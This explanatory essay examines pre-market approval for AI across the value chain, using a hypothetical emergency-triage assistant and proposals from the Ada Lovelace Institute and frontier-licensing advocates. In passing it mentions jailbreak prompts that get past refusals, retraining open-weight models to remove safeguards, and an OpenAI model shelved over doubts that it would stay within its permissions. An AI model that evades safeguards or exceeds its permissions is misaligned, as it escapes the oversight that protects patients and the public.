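# Pre-market approval along the AI value chain: base-model developers and application builders

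## The AI value chain and what pre-market approval requires

Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell or release a product until a regulator has judged the evidence and agreed. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this rule to medicines and the riskier medical devices. Calls to do the same for artificial intelligence gained ground in 2023. In May, the AI expert Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing that a safety review like the FDA's should be the first priority. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of how far the FDA's methods would work for AI, counts 43 submissions to a federal inquiry into AI accountability that cited the agency as an inspiration.

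A drug usually has one manufacturer who answers for it, but many AI products have at least two makers. One company trains a base model (also called a foundation model or, in EU law, a general-purpose AI model), which others can use to build many kinds of products. Another company turns that model into a product for one job. A government that wants approval before sale can require it for the model, the product, both or neither. Much depends on who controls and can see what along the value chain, the sequence of companies from training the model to using the product.

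### A triage assistant for an emergency department

Suppose a small software company sells a hospital an assistant for triage, the step in which an emergency department nurse sorts arriving patients by urgency. The assistant reads the nurse's notes, the vital signs and any history on file, then proposes one of five urgency levels with a short reason, which the nurse accepts or overrides. The company built the assistant on a large developer's base model, which it pays to access through a cloud provider. It added instructions, a triage protocol, a screen for the nurse and some checks on the output. The main danger is that the assistant will classify a patient having a heart attack as someone who can wait.

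The product is hypothetical. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news outlet, no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way as of September 2026.

### Who controls what, and who can see it

The base-model developer chooses the training data, trains the model, decides which requests it should refuse and sets when versions are released and retired. These decisions affect the finished product. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists refusals, content policies, output format and version control among the safety-critical features of a medical device that a third-party model may influence. If a new version starts declining questions about overdoses, a triage assistant built on it has a gap that its builder did not create. The developer may not know that anyone is using the model to triage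 patients.

There is often a host between the developer and the builder, the company whose machines run the model. A developer can host its own model, but many customers use a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the developer may then be unable to see how the model is used. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a page of documentation for its Bedrock service, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the customers' prompts nor the model's answers. Anthropic nevertheless makes human review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 and its two successors. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days and may review it, but does not pass it on to Anthropic. AWS can also suspend a customer who breaks the terms of use, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. In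 the triage case, the host may therefore hold a month of triage proposals, but it cannot tell which were wrong because it never learns what happened to the patients.

The application builder controls everything around the model: the instructions, the protocol, the hospital data the assistant may read, and the wording on the nurse's screen. It sometimes also fine-tunes the model, training it further for the task. The builder can run as many test cases as it can pay for, but it mostly cannot inspect the model's inner workings. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, notes that device makers may struggle to learn a base model's architecture, training method or data. Builders therefore depend on the developer's assurances about how the model behaves, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out.

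The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished product in its work. It decides which patients the assistant covers and whether the nurse has time to question its output. Only the hospital learns whether the man sent to the waiting room on the assistant's advice had a heart attack.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that nobody in such a chain has complete information. Companies keep some of the missing information to themselves for commercial reasons. Other information is unknown to everyone, because a risk can come from the way two companies' work combines. Suppose the developer makes the model more cautious, so that it sometimes returns no urgency level, and the builder's software treats a missing level as "not urgent". Each choice looks defensible to the company that made it, but together they leave a sick patient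 waiting.

The word "chain" is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map the relations between about 9,700 organisations. It describes a network in which one company often holds several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to others and runs its own chatbot. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the large model developers, so it probably understates how interconnected small builders are. The application builder also goes by several names. EU law calls it a "provider", Reed and colleagues call it a "deployer", and the software trade association BSA calls it an "integrator" in its position paper, *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*.

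### Access over the internet and downloaded weights

The triage company sends text over the internet to a host's machines, which run the model and send text back. The host can change or withdraw the model. Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI warns customers that software relying on its models may need occasional updates to keep working. A host can also substitute one model for another. The *Retired models policy* of Databricks, a data and AI platform, covers models that developers retire at short notice. Databricks may temporarily send requests for such a model to its replacement if the replacement is backwards compatible and has the same price. The triage nurse would then get answers from a different model, even though the triage company had not changed its code.

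With an open-weight model, the builder downloads the parameters, the numbers that training produced, and runs them on its own machines or the hospital's. The builder can keep the same version for as long as it likes and can examine and alter it freely. The developer can no longer see or control how the model is used. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that nobody can contain such a model after release and that others can retrain it to get past its safeguards. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, counts model adapters and hosting services among the often overlooked parties. These may come between the developer and the builder, so the builder may be downloading a version that someone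 else has already retrained.

A regulator that changes its mind about a hosted model can order the developer and a few hosts to stop serving it. Once a model's weights are public, no order will reach every copy, so the regulator's last chance to act on all of them is before release.

### What counts as approval

The Ada Lovelace Institute uses the term "approval gate" for a point that a product passes only when the regulator believes the evidence of safety and efficacy is sufficient. The two essential features are that someone outside the company judges the evidence and that the product stays off the market until they do. Other controls that people discuss alongside approval lack one or both of these features.

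| Control | What the triage company must do | Can an authority block the sale beforehand on the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | File its name and some facts about the product | No, only for failing to file |
| Self-declared conformity | Check the product against legal requirements and sign a declaration | No, though it can penalise a false declaration |
| Published safety report | Publish its test results and the product's known limits | No |
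| Voluntary testing | Nothing; it may invite a government laboratory to test | No, and the company may sell whatever the result |
| Liability after harm | Nothing beforehand; it pays if the product injures someone | No |
| Pre-market approval | Submit evidence and wait for a decision | Yes |

The EU's conformity assessment is a self-declaration for some products, but for others an accredited outside body has to agree, which comes close to approval. Private companies also approve products without a public authority. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, observes that Apple and Google use their own opaque procedures to decide which apps reach most phones.

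Liability can also reach further up the chain than approval does. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software, which means an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A base-model developer might therefore have to pay for a faulty triage decision even though no regulator had examined its model.

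### Ideas borrowed from product regulation

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the company. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe before marketing it. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required proof of efficacy, as the AI Now Institute recounts. FDA regulations now call for the disapproval of drugs "not shown to be safe and effective", so missing evidence counts against the applicant. Under the same principle, a triage company with no data on children could not sell its assistant for use with children, even if nobody had shown that the assistant harms them.

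The company has to prove its product safe for its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting for which it offers the product. The FDA's 2024 briefing defines intended use as the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labelling, which the agency can infer from a product's design or distribution as well as from the company's words. Intended use determines whether the FDA oversees a product. Software that analyses an individual patient and gives clinicians specific directions for diagnosis or treatment is a device that the agency oversees, and a triage assistant fits that description. The same software, sold solely for hospital administration, would probably not be a device. Testers also use the intended use to decide what to test. From "Helps nurses assign urgency to adults arriving at an emergency department", they can identify a population, a setting and a kind of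 error to count.

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I, II and III, and requires more evidence for riskier ones. The lowest-risk devices are generally exempt from review before sale. High-risk devices need what the FDA calls Premarket Approval. Other low- and moderate-risk devices take one of two lighter routes, 510(k) if a comparable device is already on the market or De Novo if there is none. All three routes are pre-market approval in the broad sense, because the company has to wait for the agency's decision before selling. Premarket Approval is rare for software, since the Ada Lovelace Institute put Class III at about 2 per cent of stand-alone medical software.

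It is uncertain which class the triage assistant would fall into. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that explicitly changes no policy and on which comments closed in October. It grades risk on two scales: how strongly the software directs or takes action, and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. An assistant that proposes urgency levels would score fairly high on the first and very high on the second. But *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, finds it unclear how the two scales map onto the three classes.

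Product regulators also distinguish a component from a finished product. Device makers have long bought in parts, including software, and under the FDA's rule for ready-made software, the maker remains responsible for the device even though it gives up control over the software's life cycle. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the maker must either isolate software of unknown origin from the critical parts of the device or show by testing that it is safe. A base model inside the triage assistant cannot be isolated, because it is the critical part. The 2026 discussion paper still keeps to the established principle. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA would evaluate the final, user-facing device against its intended use. A developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model, but according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this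 would not authorise the model for any medical use.

Some faults appear only in use, so checking continues after a product is approved and sold. This is called post-market monitoring. Drug manufacturers must report serious unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, and the agency can request recalls or require further studies. The FDA has asked whether it might accept more uncertainty about generative AI before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

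### Why a base model fits badly

Nearly every part of pre-market approval depends on a product's intended use, and a base model does not have one in the required sense. According to the FDA's 2024 briefing, developers typically do not create such models for an individual product or intend them as medical devices. One model could identify tumour tissue in a biopsy image and also power a chatbot that discusses the pathology report with the patient. Without a stated use, the regulator cannot assign a risk class, and even an applicant willing to carry the burden of proof would not know which population to test on or what error rate is acceptable.

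Timing makes pre-market approval of base models harder still. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, an effective approval gate comes after a risk has become identifiable and before it spreads. Some risks, such as unequal performance across groups of patients, become identifiable only when the setting is known, for example a hospital or a care home. A base model may be built into many products before anyone has worked out what each will do, so its risks may spread before they can be identified. The model can also change after the developer has tested it. NTIA's *Ensure accountability across the AI lifecycle and value chain*, from the US agency that ran the 2023 inquiry, observes that later fine-tuning can make a model more or less dangerous.

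Because the model is general, the product built on it can also do things the builder did not intend. The FDA gives the example of software meant to summarise a consultation that instead produces a diagnosis nobody had raised. A triage assistant could similarly add a drug dose to its urgency level. The device would then have a function that the builder had never offered or tested.

Regulators still have reason to examine the base model. Some hazards, such as help with cybercrime or biological weapons, are unrelated to the emergency department, and a medical-device reviewer would have no reason to look for them. A flaw in one widely used model can also appear in every product built on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore proposed one approval for the model and another for applications in high-risk fields. The EU and China have each divided the work in their own way.

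Pre-market approval requires deciding which authority approves what, and on whose evidence. A device regulator could judge the whole triage assistant on the builder's tests, but the builder has never seen the training data. A central AI body responsible for base models, whatever their use, could rule on the model from the developer's tests, but those may not include anything like an emergency department. If both must approve, someone has to decide how much the second reviewer may rely on the first review. If neither has to, the hospital must judge the assistant itself.

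## The case for two approvals: the base model centrally, risky uses by sector regulators

The proposal for two approvals comes from *Safe before sale*, which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute in December 2023. Stein was then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, and Dunlop led the institute's European policy work. They started from how the FDA regulates Class III medical devices, the riskiest class, and asked which parts of that approach a government could apply to base models. They recommended one approval before a model's general release and another when someone wants to use the model in a field where mistakes are dangerous, given by the authority that already oversees that field.

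They reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 people. Nine worked for civil society organisations and six were specialists in regulating medical software, including former FDA leaders. Three came from leading AI laboratories and two from outside evaluators and auditors. The authors concede that the sample is small and that many interviewees may strongly support regulation on the FDA's model. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how the FDA works than of whether its methods would suit AI. The authors do not claim that the FDA's approach is the best available, and they left comparisons with other regulators to later research.

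### Why one approval would miss risks

Stein and Dunlop distinguish the point where a risk arises from the point where it spreads beyond anyone's control. Regulators can approve even widely used medical software in advance because they understand how it could hurt someone, and the harm starts only once the product reaches customers. Nobody understands base models that well. They give the example of criminals using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write code for stealing personal information. The risk may have arisen in training, when the model learned to write all kinds of code, or at release, when it became available to people who would ask for such code. The risk could then have spread through OpenAI's own chatbot, paid access to the model or other companies' products.

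Reviewing only the base model would miss risks that appear only in a particular use. But a review limited to applications would often come too late, and it would fall on companies that cannot fix the cause of a problem. For example, only the base-model developer can filter the model's training data, and doing so once helps every product built on the model.

The paper therefore proposes that the central AI body regulating the base model handle risks that cut across contexts or could spread most widely, while sector regulators handle risks that depend on context. The central body would be responsible for the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks, and the device regulator for the risk that a triage assistant fails to recognise a heart attack. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) supports a similar division, arguing that rules for the most capable models leave sector regulators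 free to concentrate on what they know best.

Some risks concern both the central body and a sector regulator. Racial stereotyping, another of Stein and Dunlop's examples, can come from the training data, from how the developer cleaned it, or from what users ask for, so they suggest a series of tests along the whole value chain. Suppose a base model tends to read women's descriptions of chest pain as anxiety. An insurer's claims software built on that model would inherit the tendency, so it concerns the central body. But only a test in emergency departments can measure how many women would wait too long for care, so it also concerns the device regulator. Under the rule, both authorities have a reason to check for the problem, and each might assume that the other has done so.

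### The first approval: the base model

The first review would begin before the model exists. Stein and Dunlop would require developers to notify the regulator of large training runs and to document what the data contains and how they collected and processed it. Each model would also have a card recording its design, testing methods, intended uses and known risks. A register of advanced computer chips would help the regulator detect unreported large training runs. The regulator would be legally required to keep trade secrets confidential.

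Others want the state to intervene at this early stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that notification could develop into compulsory risk assessments and eventually approval of particular training runs, much as governments approve rocket launches. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that testing a finished model is not enough and that states should act before anyone develops a dangerous one. Stein and Dunlop put approval later, just before the model becomes widely available to businesses and consumers, because that is the most obvious point from which its risks can spread.

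To pass, a developer would submit the earlier documentation and several kinds of test results:

- **Internal tests.** These include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model behave badly. The developer would have to disclose what they found.
- **Outside audits.** An auditor tests a specific hypothesis, such as whether the model works less well for some groups of users. The authors want accredited auditors or the regulator itself to do this, because they found that self-assessments and audits by a company's own contractors have been of lower quality.
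- **A sandbox, where useful.** The developer releases the model on a small scale in realistic conditions while the regulator watches, rather as a drug company runs a clinical trial. Until sandboxes and enough auditors exist, the developer could give access only to a limited group, such as vetted researchers.

The developer would carry the burden of proof. Dunlop contrasted this with British practice in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *An FDA for AI?*. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, had secured early access to models, but it had to find the dangers itself. If a regulator can refuse approval, the developer has a reason to provide the evidence.

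Deciding what the developer must prove is harder, because no agreed standards for a safe base model existed in 2023. The proposal therefore has two phases. In the first, the regulator would ask for openness and exploratory evidence, and set fairly light conditions for approval. In the second, once it had learned from successive models and regulators had agreed on international standards and benchmarks, it would set fixed thresholds. It could tighten the requirements through binding guidance, without waiting for a new law. The FDA treats novel products similarly, starting with a broad criterion such as not harming the body and making it more specific as evidence comes in.

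Both phases have a weakness. In the first, the regulator can refuse a model but has no agreed standard for doing so. If a developer has filed every document and its auditors have found nothing alarming, the proposal does not settle whether the developer has proved its case. The newsletter outofcontrol, in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, objects to approval partly because "proven safe" has no clear meaning. The second phase depends on tests that can support a pass mark, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) advises regulators not to rely on benchmark scores at all. It would instead divide fields of application into high-risk ones, where a human must remain involved, and low-risk ones, where users can decide for themselves with suitable warnings. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself later found that evaluations of base models cannot by themselves establish the safety of products built on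 them, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. This finding makes the fixed thresholds look less attainable but strengthens the argument for a second approval.

The paper also leaves open whether every base model should go through the same review. It suggests sorting models into tiers, using features visible before release, such as how general or adaptable a model is, and figures available only afterwards, such as how many people and products use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also considers counting a model's commercial users to identify models on which many businesses depend. Regulators cannot use such counts to decide whether a new model needs approval, because it has no users yet. If they used the counts later to move a model into a stricter tier, the full review would come after the model was already widely used.

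### The second approval: the risky use

A regulator can ask more exact questions once it knows how a company plans to use the model. Stein and Dunlop would have each country define which fields are high-risk or critical. In those fields, existing sector regulators would decide whether a company may use the model for the proposed purpose.

The company would first carry out a deployment risk assessment to determine whether the model is safe to deploy in this setting and what safeguards it needs. The base-model developer would have to cooperate and share information. If the result was favourable, the company would then carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how the system might affect society, before anyone used the system. The regulator would receive the results of both assessments.

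It would also need evidence from tests designed for its field. The FDA and a manufacturer agree in advance on a trial's endpoints, the outcomes that will show whether a product works. For a heart stent, an endpoint could be the reduction in major cardiac events. The authors want other sector regulators to set endpoints in the same way, based on what can go wrong in their field. An outside auditor could then test the product against the field's standards, or its intended users could try it in a sandbox. The authors' examples include an observational study of software that allocates doctors' time according to patients' symptoms, which is close to triage. They warn that sector regulators may need more money, powers and support to judge such evidence.

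The AI Now Institute (2024) would emphasize this second approval because it sees "potentially intractable challenges" in applying FDA methods to base models.

### An approved model as ready-made software

The link between the two approvals would resemble the FDA's treatment of commercial off-the-shelf (ready-made) software. According to Stein and Dunlop, a manufacturer that puts such software into a product with severe risks needs additional approval, unless the software is already approved for that context. Under their scheme, any company could build an ordinary product on an approved base model without asking a regulator, but it would need a new risk assessment and further approval to build one for a critical field.

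In their example, a base model intended for a critical energy system would arrive as pre-approved off-the-shelf software. The energy regulator would still make the final decision, but the process would be "substantially easier" than for a model without the first approval. They do not describe the system or say which steps the regulator could skip.

Suppose a company wants to use the model to advise control-room staff when part of an electricity grid fails. The energy regulator could probably accept the central body's findings on the training data and on whether the model would help with cyberattacks. It would still have to test whether the model's advice was correct for that grid, during a storm, with several alarms sounding at once.

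Work on credit models gives a more specific idea of what evidence a sector regulator could reuse. Banks now validate their credit models separately, even when the models do much the same job. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), which deals with general-purpose models for data in tables, proposes that some evidence could come from a central source and serve many applications, such as evidence on robustness, behaviour under stress and known ways of failing. But many banks would then depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. Reusing evidence adds a similar danger, because a mistake in the central review would carry over into every sector review that relied on it.

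The FDA's exception for off-the-shelf software is only a partial precedent, because it covers software approved for the same context, whereas a central body would approve a base model for no particular context. Stein and Dunlop mention an FDA practice that fits better, in which a component the agency has already reviewed can get a faster review in a later device. But that component is still part of a medical product, and an approval that counts in energy, medicine and banking alike would be new.

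The scheme also has a gap between the two approvals. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) agrees that regulators should start with base-model developers, which generally have the resources to reduce risks, but warns that companies further down the chain can make a model more dangerous. A company might fine-tune an approved model in a way that weakens its safeguards, then sell it as a general chatbot. The original model has passed the first approval, and a chatbot may not count as a critical use that needs the second. Stein and Dunlop partly cover this case by having companies document the changes they foresee and requiring further checks, such as an outside audit, for substantial changes outside that list. But the regulator would first have to learn of the change, which is difficult when anyone can download and alter the model.

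The EU AI Act requires a further check when a company gives a base model a high-risk purpose, and China's filing system has two stages.

### The triage assistant's path through both approvals

Stein and Dunlop's general scheme can be applied to the hypothetical triage assistant, though they did not set out to say how the FDA should regulate base models in medicine. A central AI body would first approve the base model, and the FDA would then approve the assistant.

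1. **Notice of training.** The developer tells the central body that it plans a large training run and documents the data. The triage company may not exist yet.
2. **Tests of the model.** The developer tests the finished model, brings in outside auditors and submits the results. The central body considers dangers common to many uses, such as help with biological weapons, confident false statements and poorer performance for some groups. Nobody tests triage.
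3. **First approval.** The central body approves the model, and the developer and its hosts may sell access. A company that uses it to draft a hospital's newsletter can start selling its product immediately.
4. **Deployment risk assessment.** The triage company has to wait, because its product's mistakes could kill someone. It obtains the developer's test results and examines how the model behaves in its own software. It finds that the model sometimes returns no urgency level, so it makes the software alert the nurse whenever that happens.
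5. **Impact assessment.** The company considers who might lose out if hospitals adopt the assistant. Patients who speak little English, for example, might wait longer because the nurse's notes about them are shorter.
6. **Clinical evidence.** The company and the FDA agree on endpoints, including the share of heart attack patients whom the assistant would send to the waiting room. Several emergency departments then run it in the background, without showing its proposals to the nurses, and the company compares those proposals with what happened to the patients.
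7. **Second approval.** The FDA examines the study along with the central body's findings, then decides whether the company may sell the assistant and for which patients.
8. **Reports from use.** If the assistant later misses a heart attack, the hospital reports it to the triage company, which informs the FDA and the developer. Stein and Dunlop would also have companies report near misses.

The requirements in step 6 could depend on where the assistant falls on the two risk scales in the FDA's 2026 discussion paper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this general approach. An assistant that only makes proposals might need a smaller study than one that assigns urgency levels itself.

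For this product, the first approval would not make the second much easier, because most of the work is in the clinical study, which no test of the base model can replace. The central body's file might give the FDA information about the training data that the triage company could not obtain. But a central finding on whether the model helps with biological weapons would not reduce the FDA's work, since the FDA would not have tested for that anyway. The first approval matters more for products like the newsletter software, which no sector regulator will examine. Without a central review, their base model might reach the public with no official check.

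### Fees, limits and open questions

Two approvals need two sets of competent reviewers, and a central AI body would need new money. Stein and Dunlop want its funding to match that of regulators in fields such as medicine, aviation and nuclear power. They cite Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and its Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has about £90 million and 700 staff. An EU agency would need far more than either. Much of the money would come from compulsory fees on AI developers above a certain size, perhaps measured by turnover. Companies already pay about half of the FDA's roughly $8 billion budget and 80 per cent of the European Medicines Agency's.

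The paper presents fees as a valuable source of stable income that politicians cannot easily redirect. It also argues that oversight finds more problems when it does not depend on the industry for money or expertise. These positions are compatible if a company can neither withhold its fee nor choose its reviewer. A compulsory fee meets both conditions, unlike a contract with an auditor. A regulator with only a few large fee-payers might still hesitate to refuse approval to one of them.

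They admit that the FDA's approach is expensive, which favours large companies, so they suggest reduced fees and practical help for smaller ones. They also admit that it concentrates on danger to life and deals less well with systemic risks, those that affect society as a whole. Stein told Hendrix that the FDA's model works mainly for risks that a clinical trial can reveal. If hospitals, banks and power companies all came to depend on one base model, testing any single product would not reveal the danger. They propose public involvement, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society and rights to information and redress, but none of these gives a reviewer a pass-or-fail test for a model.

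The remaining limit is that regulators rely on industry for expertise. Stein and Dunlop write that about a quarter of the members of FDA advisory committees had conflicts of interest "in the past five years", though the article they cite dates from 2008. They add that the consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while opioid manufacturers were paying McKinsey to help sell the drugs. The problem could be worse for base models, because the few companies that build them hold so much of the knowledge. As a partial remedy, Stein and Dunlop point to the European Medicines Agency, which bars its experts from having financial interests in the industry and publishes their declarations.

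They are less certain about the central body than about the two approvals. They write that there "might be a need" for a separate regulator of base models and leave the question of a new agency to further research. They also ask what cloud hosts should be responsible for, how to divide liability, and whether a regulator could recall a base model or the products built on it. Stein told Hendrix that nobody needed to match the FDA's staff of 18,000. He added that the FDA had built its powers over a century, while AI regulators would have to start soon and move faster.

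### Britain's debate over adding the first approval

Britain already has much of the sector-by-sector half of this scheme, since its regulators each oversee the use of AI in their own field. The current argument is about what to add for base models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie says the existing approach works well for some issues but is under strain, and calls for compulsory tests of the most powerful models before deployment.

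The Ada Lovelace Institute has become more definite about a central authority. In July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It praised the AI Security Institute's technical skill but objected that the body's work depends on companies' cooperation and is not connected to enforcement. By this account, the AI Security Institute's staff could carry out much of the first review, but nobody in Britain has the authority to act on the result.

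Parliamentary committees have since taken up parts of the argument. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers testing by regulators before sale in its chapter on problems with existing protections. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's recommendations would place due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers. These duties would make developers look for risks, but would not by themselves keep a model off the market until a regulator approved it.

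Ministers have been cautious about a general AI law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026). But *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill to give itself broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. The following month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed safety evidence before release and the power to stop a model among the gaps in British regulation. A central body would need both to give or refuse the first approval.

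## The case for approving only the base model

A government could require approval only for a few powerful base models. Their developers would need permission before release, and perhaps before training, while a company building a product on an approved model would need none. Proposals for licensing frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, come closest to this position. Most proponents accept some regulation of products too, but they think the most serious dangers come from the model and that sector regulators would miss them.

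### Dangers that exist whatever the product

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the case for approving only the base model. Its 24 authors came from universities and research institutes, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They worried about models that might evade human control, cause catastrophic harm through cyberattacks or help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

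A developer may not know everything its model can do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but a particular skill can appear abruptly, and nobody can test every task a general model might perform. Users also discover abilities after release. For example, they found that telling a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding prompts that get around the refusals.

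Sector regulators are badly placed to stop people from misusing general chatbots. They supervise hospitals, banks and power companies, which are easy to find and have a business to lose. Someone who wants to make a pathogen can ask a chatbot for help without seeking any regulator's approval. Anderljung and colleagues therefore expect sector rules to be useful but to leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed.

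The risk of theft is another reason to start with the model. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, points out that a trained model is essentially a single computer file, and that anyone who copies it gets the result of hundreds of millions of dollars of work. It cites research by RAND, a US think tank, which found that even large investments in security might not keep out a determined state. A thief can take the file before any product exists, so approving products would not prevent the theft.

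Supervision should also be easier at this end of the chain. Of the thousands of organisations in the AI supply chain, very few can afford to train a frontier model, which already cost more than $100 million in 2024. A regulator could spend more time on each request for approval and would need fewer experts. The number of developers may grow, however. *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters and that a model with 7 billion outperformed it by late 2023. As training becomes more efficient, more companies will be able to build a dangerous model, and a regulator that looks only at the largest companies will miss some of them.

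### Licensing training as well as release

Anderljung and colleagues consider requiring one licence to develop a frontier model and another to release it widely. The release licence would work much like drug approval. They doubt that a release licence would be enough, partly because a model could be stolen and partly because the developer's staff and paid testers use it before it is sold. A developer might also never sell the model, and instead sell the inventions it produces.

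Internal use matters more now than it did in 2023. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026. A model that helps build its successor can have large effects before any customer sees it.

Under the 2023 proposal, a developer seeking a licence to train might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. American law already requires approval this early in other fields. Testing an experimental aircraft requires a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

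The authors did not think the models of 2023 justified any of this. They would reserve licensing for activities that might cause large-scale harm and that lighter rules could not control. They also warned that a government acting too early might lock in poor standards, strengthen established companies and slow safety research.

### The approval stages in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, turns the idea into a procedure. Its main inspiration is the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose developer planned to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or a hundred trillion trillion. No model had reached that figure at the time. The process has five phases:

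1. Ideation. The developer discusses its plans informally with the agency and reports how much computing power it intends to use. Most projects below the threshold leave the process here.
2. Before training. The developer applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model's design and data, gives a timetable, forecasts the model's abilities at several points during training, and sets out its safety measures and the security of its data centres. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks the application, and training may not begin until the agency agrees.
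3. Training. The agency monitors the work. Meanwhile it draws up, with the developer, a Certification Basis, which lists the requirements for legal release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each requirement.
4. Compliance. The developer carries out the experiments and the agency verifies them. If the results are satisfactory, the agency issues a deployment card stating how the developer may release the model, along with instructions for keeping it safe.
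5. After release. The developer maintains the required safeguards and the agency keeps watch. It should be able to order a recall if new dangers emerge.

The forecasts in the second phase determine how strict the agency will be during training. Suppose a developer predicts that its half-trained model will answer between 60 and 70 per cent of virology questions correctly, but it answers 85 per cent correctly. The agency could pause the training or look more closely, because the developer had prepared for a weaker model. A developer that forecast too high a score would have paid for precautions it did not need. Either mistake hurts the developer, so it has a reason to forecast honestly.

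But *Certified Safe* concedes that the forecasting methods may not reveal an ability that appears abruptly. Such abilities are a large part of the case for licensing. Aircraft engineers also know far more about what makes a plane safe than anyone knows about what makes a frontier model safe. The Certification Basis would have to list everything a safe model must do or not do, and the developer would need a convincing experiment for each item. *Certified Safe* treats this as perhaps the most troubling difficulty. It also warns that a company could submit false results, release a different model from the one approved, or secretly use an unapproved model internally.

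### From licensing to disclosure

In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of RAND both supported licensing in testimony to the US Senate, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a proposed framework for an AI law. Congress did not enact it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required only reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

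Anthropic supported weaker laws during this period. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company could foresee dangerous models but did not know exactly what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, hoping the evidence would help legislators write better rules later. These became the state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

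Amodei thinks it is now time for binding rules, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks showed that a frontier model could threaten banks and infrastructure. If he is right, at least one field now meets the condition that Anderljung and colleagues set for licensing.

### Hinton's and Amodei's proposals

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prizewinner whose neural network research underlies modern AI, called for FDA-style approval of AI in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. In a podcast interview, Hinton said that convincing the FDA costs a drug company roughly a billion dollars and that AI companies should face at least that cost. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), adds that OpenAI had shelved its latest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would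 follow instructions and stay within its permissions. OpenAI made that decision itself, whereas Hinton's proposal would have required it to convince a regulator before selling the model.

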